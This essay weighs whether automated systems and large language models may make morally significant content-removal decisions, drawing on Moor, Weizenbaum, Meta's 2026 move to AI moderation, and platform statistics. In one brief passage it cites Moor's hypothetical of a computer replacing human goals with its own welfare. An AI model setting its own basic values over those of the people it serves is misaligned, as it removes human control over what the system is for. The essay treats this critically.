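# Whether significant moral decisions require a morally autonomous agent

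## The question and the argument it turns on

Content removal means taking down a user's post or closing a user's account for breaking a law or a platform's rules. On large platforms, much of this is now done by automated systems, meaning software that selects an outcome without a person deciding the case. These include simple keyword filters and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many removals matter little, but some silence a witness or cut a trader off from customers, and people disagree about whether software may decide those cases. One side holds that morally significant decisions should be made only by a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. The other holds that any decision-maker is acceptable if its decisions turn out well enough. Many of the arguments come from earlier disputes over the same question about judges, psychiatrists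 and weapons.

### The air-strike footage

Suppose a user posts air strike footage that shows dead civilians. The platform bars graphic violence but exempts posts that document abuses. An automated system removes the post, and no person looks at it.

The platform's rule and the removal both have real counterparts. Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, Meta removes the most graphic material, puts warning labels on other material, and recognises that users may share such images to expose or condemn abuses. In December 2023 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, ruled on an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. According to *Al Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta's notice on the case, the caption included the question "What are you waiting for?" and tagged human rights and news organisations. The Oversight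 Board found that Meta's systems had removed the video and rejected the user's appeal automatically, without human review, based on a classifier score, which is software's estimate of how likely a post is to break a rule. After the attacks of October 7 Meta had also lowered the score needed to remove graphic content, which made mistaken removals more likely. PBS reported that Meta eventually reversed the decision.

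That removal was plainly wrong because it was a mistake. The air-strike case is harder if the software was right to remove the footage. But a removal can follow the rules and still be the worse choice. In a case about a graphic video from Sudan, the Oversight Board held that the initial removal complied with Meta's rules, but that the post had significant public interest value and that Meta did well to restore it behind a warning screen. So suppose that removing the air-strike footage both followed the rules and was the better choice. The exemption did not cover it, and a careful person who knew the whole context would also have taken it down, perhaps because close shots identified survivors and put them in danger. Has anything still gone wrong? If not, the only objection is to mistakes, and the remedy is a better classifier, but if so, the objection is to who or what made the decision, and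 accuracy alone will not answer it.

### The argument and its critics

The case for answering yes has four steps.

1. Removing a post can be a significant moral decision.
2. Only a morally autonomous agent may make a significant moral decision.
3. Automated systems are not morally autonomous agents.
4. So automated systems may not make the decision to remove a post when that decision is a significant moral one.

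A significant moral decision is a choice that seriously affects someone's interests or rights and calls for weighing moral considerations. The decision about the air-strike footage is a plausible example. Meta's *Policy Forum* (2023), a presentation by the company's policy team, gives three reasons for prohibiting extremely graphic videos: the dignity of the people shown, the danger of normalising violence and the risk of trauma to viewers. The team weighed these against the use of some such videos to raise awareness of atrocities. Whoever decides about the footage has to weigh the same considerations or ignore some of them. Because the first step of the argument is limited by the word "can", the argument does not apply to the deletion of ordinary spam.

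A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Moral autonomy is the capacity to recognise moral reasons for oneself and to govern one's conduct by them. Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, for a machine that runs without supervision. The removal system is autonomous in this sense, since nobody watches it work, but it may have no moral autonomy. A junior moderator whose supervisor checks every decision has moral autonomy but works under supervision.

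The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic must reject one of them. Critics of premise 1 think that taking down a video only enforces a private service's terms, or applies a rule that other people have already weighed, so any moral decision was made when the rule was written. Premise 2 is the agent requirement, and its opponents hold the outcome view, on which any decider is acceptable if its decisions turn out well enough. Critics of premise 3 have a high opinion of current or future systems. A language model that processes the caption, applies the exemption and gives a sensible explanation might seem to respond to moral reasons about as well as most people do. Defenders can reply that a morally autonomous agent needs something more, such as consciousness, but they cannot set the standard so high that a tired human moderator working quickly through a queue also fails it.

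### Whether software decides anything

Another critic accepts all three premises but is unpersuaded, arguing that software never decides anything because the platform decides and software is its instrument. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) answered this objection with two distinctions that are needed for the rest of the debate.

He first separated two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, whatever led up to the selection. A person told by a conjuror to pick any card makes a decision in this sense by taking one. In the broad sense, it means looking into the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. A coin toss can settle a matter only in the narrow sense, and the objector supposes that the same is true of computers.

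Moor's counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program written by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. A complete search of the game would have involved perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, so the program looked only a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial formula in which each term stood for some feature of the board. It adjusted the weights of the terms by playing many games, sometimes against itself. It started as a poor player and went on to beat a human champion. Moor considered this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. He also did not accept that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else.

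Some removal systems are closer to the coin and others to the checkers player. A classifier that compares a score with a threshold does analyse the footage. But if nothing in the score reflects why the user posted it, the system takes no account of the exemption, which is what makes the removal a moral matter. A language model that processes the caption and the policy together, and compares removal with a warning screen, comes much closer to deciding in the broad sense. Defenders of the agent requirement therefore cannot rely on the claim that software never does more than a coin flip does.

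Moor also distinguishes the power to decide, which requires being in the right situation and having the authority, from the ability to decide, which is competence. Many people may have the ability to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power. Voters use the president to make decisions, but that doesn't mean the president makes none. A platform that uses software to decide on removals has likewise handed over some of its power, and in Moor's words "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". The agent requirement is best understood as a claim about power. Someone who defends it can accept that a system separates documentation from gore better than people do and still deny that a platform should give it the authority to decide on removals.

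### How demanding the requirement is

Premise 2 has at least three versions, and they lead to very different conclusions about the footage.

If the requirement is absolute, it forbids automated removal however large the benefit. If human reviewers made twice as many mistakes as the software, or took four days while the video spread, the platform would still have to use them or leave the video up.

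Others may take it as a pro tanto reason, which is a real reason that other reasons can outweigh. Something is then lost when no morally autonomous agent decides about the footage, but a platform might accept that loss to protect survivors quickly or to spare its staff from watching thousands of such videos. The fourth step then establishes only that there is a reason against letting the system decide, and somebody has to work out how strong that reason is.

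The mildest version requires only that a morally autonomous agent somewhere in the process be answerable for the decision, such as the manager who chose the threshold and has to defend it, or a reviewer who hears the appeal. Software may then select the outcome, so the fourth step no longer follows as written. The argument supports only a ban on systems for which no such person is answerable.

The versions of the agent requirement have different implications for the Al-Shifa case. On the absolute version, the first automated removal was already wrong. Someone who asks only for answerability could tolerate that removal but object to the automatic rejection of the appeal, or to the fact that nobody had to defend the lowered threshold. The Oversight Board criticised insufficient human oversight on the ground that it can lead to the incorrect removal of speech of public interest. Someone who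 holds the outcome view could agree, so the criticism does not necessarily support the agent requirement.

### Two families of moral theory

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. If a person and a program would each remove the footage with the same results for everyone, a consequentialist sees no moral difference. A consequentialist may still oppose automated removal because of the effects of the whole practice, such as errors that repeat across millions of posts, users who stop trusting the platform, and moderators who get out of the habit of judging hard cases. This objection applies only where such effects occur. Someone can also hold the outcome view about content removal without being a consequentialist about everything else. They might think, for example, that people have rights but that none of them concerns who moderates content.

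Deontological theories hold that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when the outcome is somewhat worse. A deontologist will typically say that a court may not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. The agent requirement fits these theories better, because a person with a right to a certain kind of decision can complain of not getting it even when the result would have been the same. But deontology alone does not establish the requirement. Perhaps the user has a right only against wrongful removal, in which case correct removal by software does not violate it. Premise 2 also requires that the user, or someone else with a stake in the footage, have a right to a particular kind of decider, or that the platform have a duty to provide one.

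### Weizenbaum, Moor and the matter of "bases"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early version of the argument. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning users' typed remarks back into questions, and he was startled by how readily users confided in it. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the best-known passage from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct. But he held that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought the limits on the use of computers were a matter of what people ought to do, and that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody ought to give them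 tasks that demand wisdom.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) argued that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied that he had seen no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain.

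The same reply raises a different kind of objection, Weizenbaum's fear that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects and so do unacceptable harm to human culture. A consequentialist can weigh that harm along with every other consequence, so it gives no special support to premise 2. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a 1972 passage that raises a third concern, that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, there is no basis for challenging it. The mildest version of the requirement addresses this concern, which also arises when a user's appeal is sent back to a classifier.

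Moor challenged Weizenbaum's use of the word "bases". He wrote that Weizenbaum treats computers as outsiders to human affairs and so confuses lack of information with lack of competence, when an informed outsider can decide well. A physician from elsewhere may make better medical decisions for a community than any of its members, and a computer may be very competent at making decisions about bacterial infections though it never has one. Moor also found the word ambiguous. If "bases" means the computer's internal operation, then whether it matches the human one depends on how it is described. Samuel's checkers program looked ahead like a human player but scored positions with a polynomial, as few humans would. If the word means the justifications a computer could offer, these might conceivably be outstanding and even include a superb theory of justice. Moor conceded that this may never happen,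 but said Weizenbaum had given no reason to think it impossible.

The reply succeeds against "always and necessarily" but does less damage to the agent requirement. Moor allowed that there may be good reasons not to grant outsiders the power to make some decisions, and proving a system's ability does not settle whether it should have that power. His two meanings of "bases" also omit a third, the reasons for which the decider acts, if it acts for reasons at all. A removal system might attach a faultless paragraph about the dignity of the dead to every notice it sends, even though it decides each removal only by whether a score crosses a threshold.

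Moor did not regard the computers he had in mind as persons, and he held them causally but not legally or morally responsible for their decisions. Humans therefore had a continuing responsibility to ask how the computer had been shown to be competent and why, given their values, it was better to use it than a person. This view is close to accepting premise 3 while rejecting premise 2 in its absolute form, and it is also close to the demand for answerability. Moor and Weizenbaum still disagree about a case in which a competent machine decides correctly, a human is responsible for the decision, and all the effects are good. Moor would allow the machine to decide, but Weizenbaum thought the basis of the decision could still be one that nobody should accept.

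## Which decisions in content removal are significant moral ones

Critics of premise 1 are partly right that people make the moral choices before a person or software reviews a particular post. Five kinds of decision affect whether the air-strike footage stays up, and people make three of them before the user uploads it. They write the rule, choose the examples software learns it from, and set the score at which software acts. After the upload, a person or software applies the rule to the post and, if the user objects, decides the appeal.

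### From the rule to the appeal

The philosopher Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, describes how platforms' trust-and-safety teams write the rules on threats, hate speech, graphic content and much else, while engineers test whether the rules are feasible and moderators and software enforce them. The trust-and-safety teams do the most open-ended moral weighing, as Meta's did over graphic videos. Their rules seldom just restate the law. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. Somebody at the company had to make a moral judgment to write those terms, even though a critic would be right that nearly all removals only enforce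 them.

The platform then needs a classifier to learn from posts that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden, and those people make mistakes and disagree. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Feerst warns against treating disagreement as inaccuracy. People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so a program can be more or less accurate about it. If fifty people cannot agree on whether a post is hate speech, the software has no agreed answer to match. Choosing whose labels to use therefore settles part of what the rule means in practice. If the labellers treat every slur as an insult, the software will probably do the same, even if the policy's writers wanted to protect satire.

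The classifier gives each new post a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it removes a post. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *p* that the post breaks the rule. Let *L* be the harm of leaving up a post that breaks it, and *R* the harm of removing one that doesn't. Leaving the post up has an expected harm of *pL*, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*, so removal does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *L*). A threshold of 95% therefore makes sense only if wrongly removing a post is 19 times as bad as wrongly leaving one up. At 80% the ratio is four. Engineers may never discuss the threshold in these terms, and may pick a number because it keeps the queue for human reviewers short, but their choice still trades wrongly removed posts against harmful ones that stay up. The same threshold applies to a whole class of posts, so a war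 reporter's footage gets the same *R* as a clip from a horror film.

To exempt breastfeeding pictures from removal, a platform could use confidence thresholds instead of a person's judgment about context. In one of Feerst's examples, software blocks a picture when it is more than 95% confident that the picture shows a nipple and more than 80% confident that there is no baby in it.

Meta, which had lowered its threshold for graphic content before the Al-Shifa removal, later moved towards fewer removals. In January 2025 it decided to scan less for minor violations. Its chief global affairs officer explained that scanning for everything had removed too much that should have stayed up, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected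 the accuracy figures that platforms published for the second half of 2025. For Facebook, Meta reported 96% precision (the share of items its systems picked out that did break a rule) and 52% recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the systems caught). TikTok reported 98% and 94%. These are the companies' own measurements, but they show how differently two platforms can describe the balance between mistaken removals and missed violations.

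At the fourth stage, software or a person applies the rule to one post. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists three main technologies. Rate limits stop bots by restricting how fast an account can act. Matching finds identical or nearly identical copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Artificial intelligence can also catch previously unseen material. The table gives Facebook's content removals in the European Union from January to June 2025, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. Each percentage is Meta's count of automated removals divided by its total.

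| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam accounts for nearly half of the total, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to other kinds of removal. Software made a much smaller share of the removals that depend more on context, though it still made over 450,000 for hateful conduct. When someone in the EU formally reported a post as illegal, a person reviewed it, and the median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

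Human reviewers receive in-depth training and often specialise in a region or a type of policy, according to Meta. In some regions a tool highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and tooltips explain certain words and how they should affect the decision. Many reviewers work for outside firms. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, describes a past lawsuit by contractors in Kenya who said they earned $1.50 an hour for viewing disturbing posts and developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems. Working conditions and tools affect how much a reviewer can weigh each decision. A reviewer who removes whatever the tool highlights applies the rule about as mechanically as a filter would, and it is a further question whether such a reviewer exercises moral autonomy.

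An appeal gives somebody a second chance to weigh the considerations. Since the EU's Digital Services Act gave users a right to challenge decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure is an error rate for all removals, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. An appeal also achieves little if the reviewer can't see the content. According to the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, platforms failed to provide the content needed for an independent review in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

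### Referees and triage nurses

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a student essay written for a competition, Alrawashdeh (2023) draws a distinction that makes the critics' case more precise. Original decisions require independent and often creative thought, while derivative decisions implement original ones and leave less room for such thought. For example, a sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when trying to carry out the governing body's vision of the game.

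Alrawashdeh's other main example is a nurse who sorts patients by urgency in an emergency department. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines treat women her age as low risk for heart problems, so the nurse puts her near the back of the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Perhaps nobody is at fault, since even perfect guidelines will fail some patients. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh thinks the responsibility lies with whoever wrote them, because the nurse did his job correctly. She concludes that computers may make derivative decisions but that only moral agents should make original ones, because someone has to be open to blame for those.

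A critic of premise 1 can apply this to content removal by treating the policy team as the governing body and the person or system that handles the air-strike footage as the referee. If the analogy holds, a platform can automate every removal without handing over any significant moral decision.

But a derivative decision can still be morally significant. Alrawashdeh counts judges among those who make derivative decisions, because they apply laws that others wrote. Yet a judge applying a statute may have to choose between two years in prison and ten, which is a grave choice that requires moral weighing. Alrawashdeh's distinction concerns where responsibility lies. A decision's moral significance depends on how seriously it affects someone and how much weighing the rule leaves to the decision-maker.

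Some rules leave almost no room for judgment. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour settles nearly every case in advance, while a duty to drive with reasonable care leaves drivers to work out what care requires on an icy road. Platforms use both kinds of rule. A ban on posting the same link a hundred times in an hour is like the speed limit, while an exemption for posts that condemn abuses is more like the duty to drive with care. Alrawashdeh accepts that the line between the two kinds of decision is often blurry and that many cases mix them. When she wrote her essay, for instance, she chose the arguments and examples, but the competition set the question and word limit.

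Alrawashdeh's nurse also has more to decide than she allows. Suppose the woman turns grey and struggles to breathe, and the guidelines don't mention this. The nurse has to decide whether to move her up the queue, and if he doesn't, having followed the list would be a poor excuse. Alrawashdeh thinks a nurse who broke the rules would violate his professional duties. That may be true in ordinary cases, but here he has to judge whether the rule was meant to cover what he sees.

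Derivative decisions can also become original ones. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained language models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. A reviewer who restores a joke may think she is settling one user's complaint. If her decision becomes a training example, it also helps determine how a model treats later jokes, much as a court's ruling can bind later courts.

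### Four posts

Spam is the easiest case. A seller of fake sunglasses posts the same link on two thousand pages, and a filter deletes every copy. The seller loses little he was entitled to, and the only question is whether the posts fit a pattern. The removal would be more serious if the filter mistook an honest trader's announcement for spam and closed the account she depends on. Even then, the error would be factual, and there would have been no competing moral considerations to weigh.

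The stakes are high when a file matches a known image of child abuse. A person has already judged what the image shows, so matching software only has to establish that a new upload is the same file or a near copy. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million reports about shared or re-shared abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the last quarter of 2025. A false match can ruin an innocent person's life, as Feerst notes. But no competing consideration could justify leaving a true match up, so deleting it requires accuracy and hardly any weighing. This removal therefore meets only the stakes part of the two-part definition of a significant moral decision. Deciding whether to close the account is harder because it requires judgment about the uploader, who may be a collector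 or may have forwarded the file in outrage to get someone to act.

Suppose that a comedian posts a mock recruitment advert for a racist group, with a slur in it, on a platform that bans slurs as attacks but allows posts that mock or condemn their use. The reviewer has to settle the factual question of what the comedian meant and how readers are likely to take it. There is also a moral question. If some readers will miss the joke and share the advert in earnest, and people the slur targets will see it without the context, someone has to judge how much of this those people should put up with for the sake of ridiculing racists. The people who wrote the policy may never have considered a post like this one, and a tool that highlights the slur helps the reviewer find the word but doesn't help with that judgment. Earlier machine-learning tools sometimes handled satire poorly, according to heise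 online. Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all’intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article based on the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees, lists irony, local references and ambiguous phrases among the things newer systems can still misread.

The air-strike footage needs the most weighing because the rule exempts posts that document abuses. Whoever applies the rule must consider what the footage documents and whether its value as evidence justifies showing these particular dead and wounded people. Options short of removal include a warning screen and demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 284,781 items of violent and graphic content in the EU, all of them automatically, and removed 26,177. Automated decisions to demote such material were therefore far more common than removals, whether by people or software.

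A platform could avoid case-by-case weighing by dropping the exemption and banning all visible corpses. Applying that rule would be almost entirely derivative, and software might do it well. Crude rules also have some merit, since users can predict them and moderators can't bend them to favour their friends. But the people who wrote this rule would have made a plainly significant moral decision, that some witnesses will lose their evidence. So a platform can concentrate the moral decisions in the writing of its rules, as the critics say, but they are wrong to assume that platforms have done so, because the exemptions for condemnation and public interest leave hard questions to whoever applies them.

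### Leaving a post up

Howard argues that platforms also need a justification for leaving harmful posts up. He treats companies as agents with duties, including a duty to protect people from harm when doing so isn't too burdensome, just as a passer-by has a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Platforms should therefore take down dangerous speech once they know about it. This duty alone doesn't require them to look for it, because the passer-by's duty to save a child he comes across doesn't require him to hire a network of lifeguards.

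Howard derives the more demanding duty from complicity. A car park company that refuses to install proper lighting, although it can foresee that criminals will use the dark, wrongly contributes to their crimes. A platform that provides a space in which users will foreseeably incite violence, and takes no reasonable steps against it, is complicit in the same way, even if it never wanted the incitement. It therefore has to search for such posts and delete them. Its duty is stricter still when its algorithms recommend the posts to more people, which Howard compares to selling a terrorist a larger weapon. These duties are limited by the burden of fulfilling them. A platform could rule out all harmful speech only by closing, just as a car park company could rule out all crime only by closing, and this would deprive the public of something valuable.

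Most of Howard's argument concerns wrongful speech, such as incitement, hate speech and dangerous falsehoods. A user who posts air-strike footage to expose an atrocity may be doing nothing wrong. But the duty to protect people from harm applies whether or not anyone has acted wrongly, so a platform can still have a reason to remove close shots that endanger survivors.

The main objection comes from defenders of free speech such as the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, whom Howard quotes. Kramer thinks that the large platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral as a state. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to allow pornography, which few people believe. He adds that newspapers matter to public debate without having to be neutral between viewpoints, and that platforms cannot imprison anyone for what they post. These are good replies to the claim that platforms may not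 moderate lawful speech, but Premise 1 doesn't depend on them, because removal decisions can matter a great deal morally on either view. If Kramer is right, removing a permitted post violates someone's right to free expression, and if Howard is right, failing to remove a dangerous one can make the platform complicit in harm.

Howard's argument also creates a problem for the strictest form of the agent requirement. Software decides to leave posts up as well as to take them down. According to EMARKETER, Meta has used language models to take posts out of the queue for human review when it is confident that they break no rule. If one of those posts is a real threat, no reviewer sees it unless something else returns it to the queue. Anyone who thinks a person must make the decision to remove a dangerous post should presumably think the same about the decision to keep it up. A platform would then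 need people to look at every post that might be dangerous, which could easily be a greater burden than Howard thinks anyone can reasonably demand. He doesn't require human deciders, and he expects the search for harmful posts to use both software and thousands of moderators. He adds that a complete theory would have to address bias in automated moderation and the harm that moderators suffer.

### Meta's change of practice in 2026

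On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on large language models and that Accenture was one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

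Meta's plan divides the work roughly as Alrawashdeh would. Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts would stay in charge of writing policies and of designing, training and evaluating the systems. People would also make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures and on reports to the police. Meta listed repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to software. The air-strike footage could fall on either side of this division, since it is graphic content and also a hard case about evidence of war. A person will see it only if it is first recognised as a hard case. If software does that sorting, a mistake may keep the footage from reaching anyone who could weigh the case properly.

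In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to heise online, that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. A Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figure to people with knowledge of the matter and adds that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content. Human reviewers still usually handled appeals. That half covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to people, and software was already making most removals without them. As a rough illustration, if 81 of every 100 removals were already automatic, as on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, and software took over half of the rest, the number would rise to about 90. The change may matter more to premise 1 than that increase suggests, because the posts that older software had passed to people probably included many of the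 ones that need weighing.

Figures for the whole industry are less reliable. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it held about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, and platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total includes decisions about a huge number of product listings on shopping sites, so it is not a figure for social media. Platforms also fill in the statements differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated in the second half of 2025, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta reported extensive automation for the same period. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it made them almost instantly.

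By its own count, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That rate is low partly because most posts are never candidates for removal. About one in ten removals was a mistake, according to figures from Meta's report for that quarter in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The second figure is more relevant to a user whose footage has disappeared, because it measures how often removals are wrong.

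In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that some teams had lost half their staff and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise may reflect the new systems, but the counts depend partly on how many people report their cases, and they don't show that software closed the accounts.

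Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. Even if both figures are right, a system could achieve these averages by doing much better than people on scams and rather worse on satire. Feerst's difficulty about labels also applies to the comedian's advert, because reasonable people may disagree about whether removing it was a mistake.

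## Judging decisions by their outcomes

Meta claims that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do. If an independent auditor confirmed this for satire and war footage as well as scams, then on the outcome view Meta should let the software decide. A critic who still wants a person to decide has to explain what the person contributes that justifies the extra mistakes.

### Which decider does best

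On the outcome view, whether to use a decider depends on how well it is likely to do over many cases, compared with the available alternatives, including tired moderators with a long queue. A coin toss might give the right answer about the air-strike footage, but that wouldn't justify moderating a platform by coin toss. All the effects count, including delay, expense, harm to reviewers and the loss of users' trust.

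The best argument for judging decisions by their outcomes is that insisting on a human decision-maker can harm people who would otherwise have been spared. If human reviewers leave up more threats and take down more innocent posts than an automated system would, some people suffer threats and others lose their posts only because the platform insisted on human reviewers. The platform would have to tell them that it could have prevented the harm but thought it more important that a person decide.

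Consequentialists can make this argument without expecting software to understand morality, because they distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Their criterion is that the right act is the one with the best consequences. But a lifeguard who stopped to estimate the consequences of every possible rescue would save fewer swimmers than one who followed the drill, so consequentialists should favor the drill. For the same reason, they may favor having moderators apply the platform's rules without trying to predict each post's effects.

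A decider therefore doesn't need to know what makes its decisions right. The drill works for lifeguards who have never thought about moral theory, and a classifier might make good removals even though nothing in it represents a moral consideration. Giving out the authority to decide also has consequences, so a consequentialist will give it to whichever person, program or combination of the two would produce the best results.

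A consequentialist could adopt the agent requirement as a decision procedure. If platforms that were free to automate always persuaded themselves that cheap software was good enough, a rule that people must always decide might do more good than judging each system on its merits. But this argument depends on how platforms behave, and would no longer hold if they became more careful.

### Evidence of competence

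Moor thought people should judge how well a computer makes decisions the same way they judge a person, by looking at its record and the justifications it offers. Which matters more depends on how clear the standards are.

Under clear standards, anyone can tell whether a decision, or a series of decisions, was correct. In betting on horses, for example, a gambler's record of wins and losses matters far more than the reasons she can give for her picks. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to call correct or incorrect. Nobody can judge a professor's grading by counting the "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why a particular essay got the grade it did. Many decisions fall between these extremes.

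Moor's example of a computer that worked under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. Because experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, its record could never be entirely clear, but in a preliminary evaluation they found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

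Spam removal resembles horse betting, so a good record is nearly all the evidence a platform needs. Judging the air-strike footage is more like the professor's grading, where an overall error rate is much less informative. An evaluator would also want to know whether the system can explain why this footage does or doesn't count as documenting an abuse.

It is harder to test how a language model reached a verdict than it was with MYCIN, which cited the rules it had used. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and may have little to do with how it reached the verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example from Ministral-8B, a small model. The researchers gave the model a text labelled non-toxic and a list of reasons for that label, then asked whether any further reason was needed. It added that the text used derogatory language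 about Islam, which is a reason for the opposite label. One bad answer from a small model doesn't show how often larger models fail in this way, but evaluators would have to check that a model's reasons support its verdicts before treating those reasons as evidence of competence.

Moor also warned against accepting "the computer says so" as a justification. A company might announce that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the computer had only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. A removal notice that gives reasons the classifier never used is similarly misleading.

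### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even if a computer can decide competently, it might not be right to let it decide. Moor considered three general limits on what computers may decide, and thought each was plausible but wrong.

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people and so save many lives, that would outweigh people's wish to make them.
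- **Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.** Some factory work and long space journeys are so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Suppose that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and that accidents soared whenever passengers took over. It would then be better not to let passengers take over.

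The second counterexample applies to content removal. Disturbing posts harm the people who review them, so a platform might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions from software on the most graphic material. The third counterexample would apply only if human reviewers introduced more mistakes than they corrected, and the many decisions that platforms have reversed on appeal give little reason to think they do.

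All three counterexamples depend on the consequences being far better when the maxim is broken, so they are a serious problem for anyone who treats the agent requirement as absolute. That person would have to let patients die so that people could make the medical decisions. Someone who treats the requirement as a pro tanto reason, which better consequences can outweigh, can accept all three.

Moor accepted only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their order of priority. He had in mind goals such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth. People judge other decisions by these goals and have no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. If a computer replaced them with the goal of promoting computer welfare to the detriment of humans, its decisions could turn out very well by the new standards. He thought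 the prohibition would leave computers plenty to decide, because people rarely change their basic goals.

The prohibition may be more restrictive in content removal, where even choosing a threshold means setting priorities between free expression and protection. If a platform's instructions are vague, its software may in effect set those priorities. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used posts from Bluesky, a social network, to test models that process both text and images. Given only the names and definitions of the banned categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the models' flagging rate. With the shorter instructions, the balance between expression and protection came largely from the models' training, not from Bluesky's choices. To respect the prohibition,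 a platform would have to state its priorities in detail and check that its software follows them.

A consequentialist might object that a computer could one day have better values than ours. But someone would have to judge that they were better, and could do so only by the values people already hold. People sometimes change their values after hearing a good argument, and the prohibition allows a computer to offer one but not to settle the matter.

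### Reasons to automate

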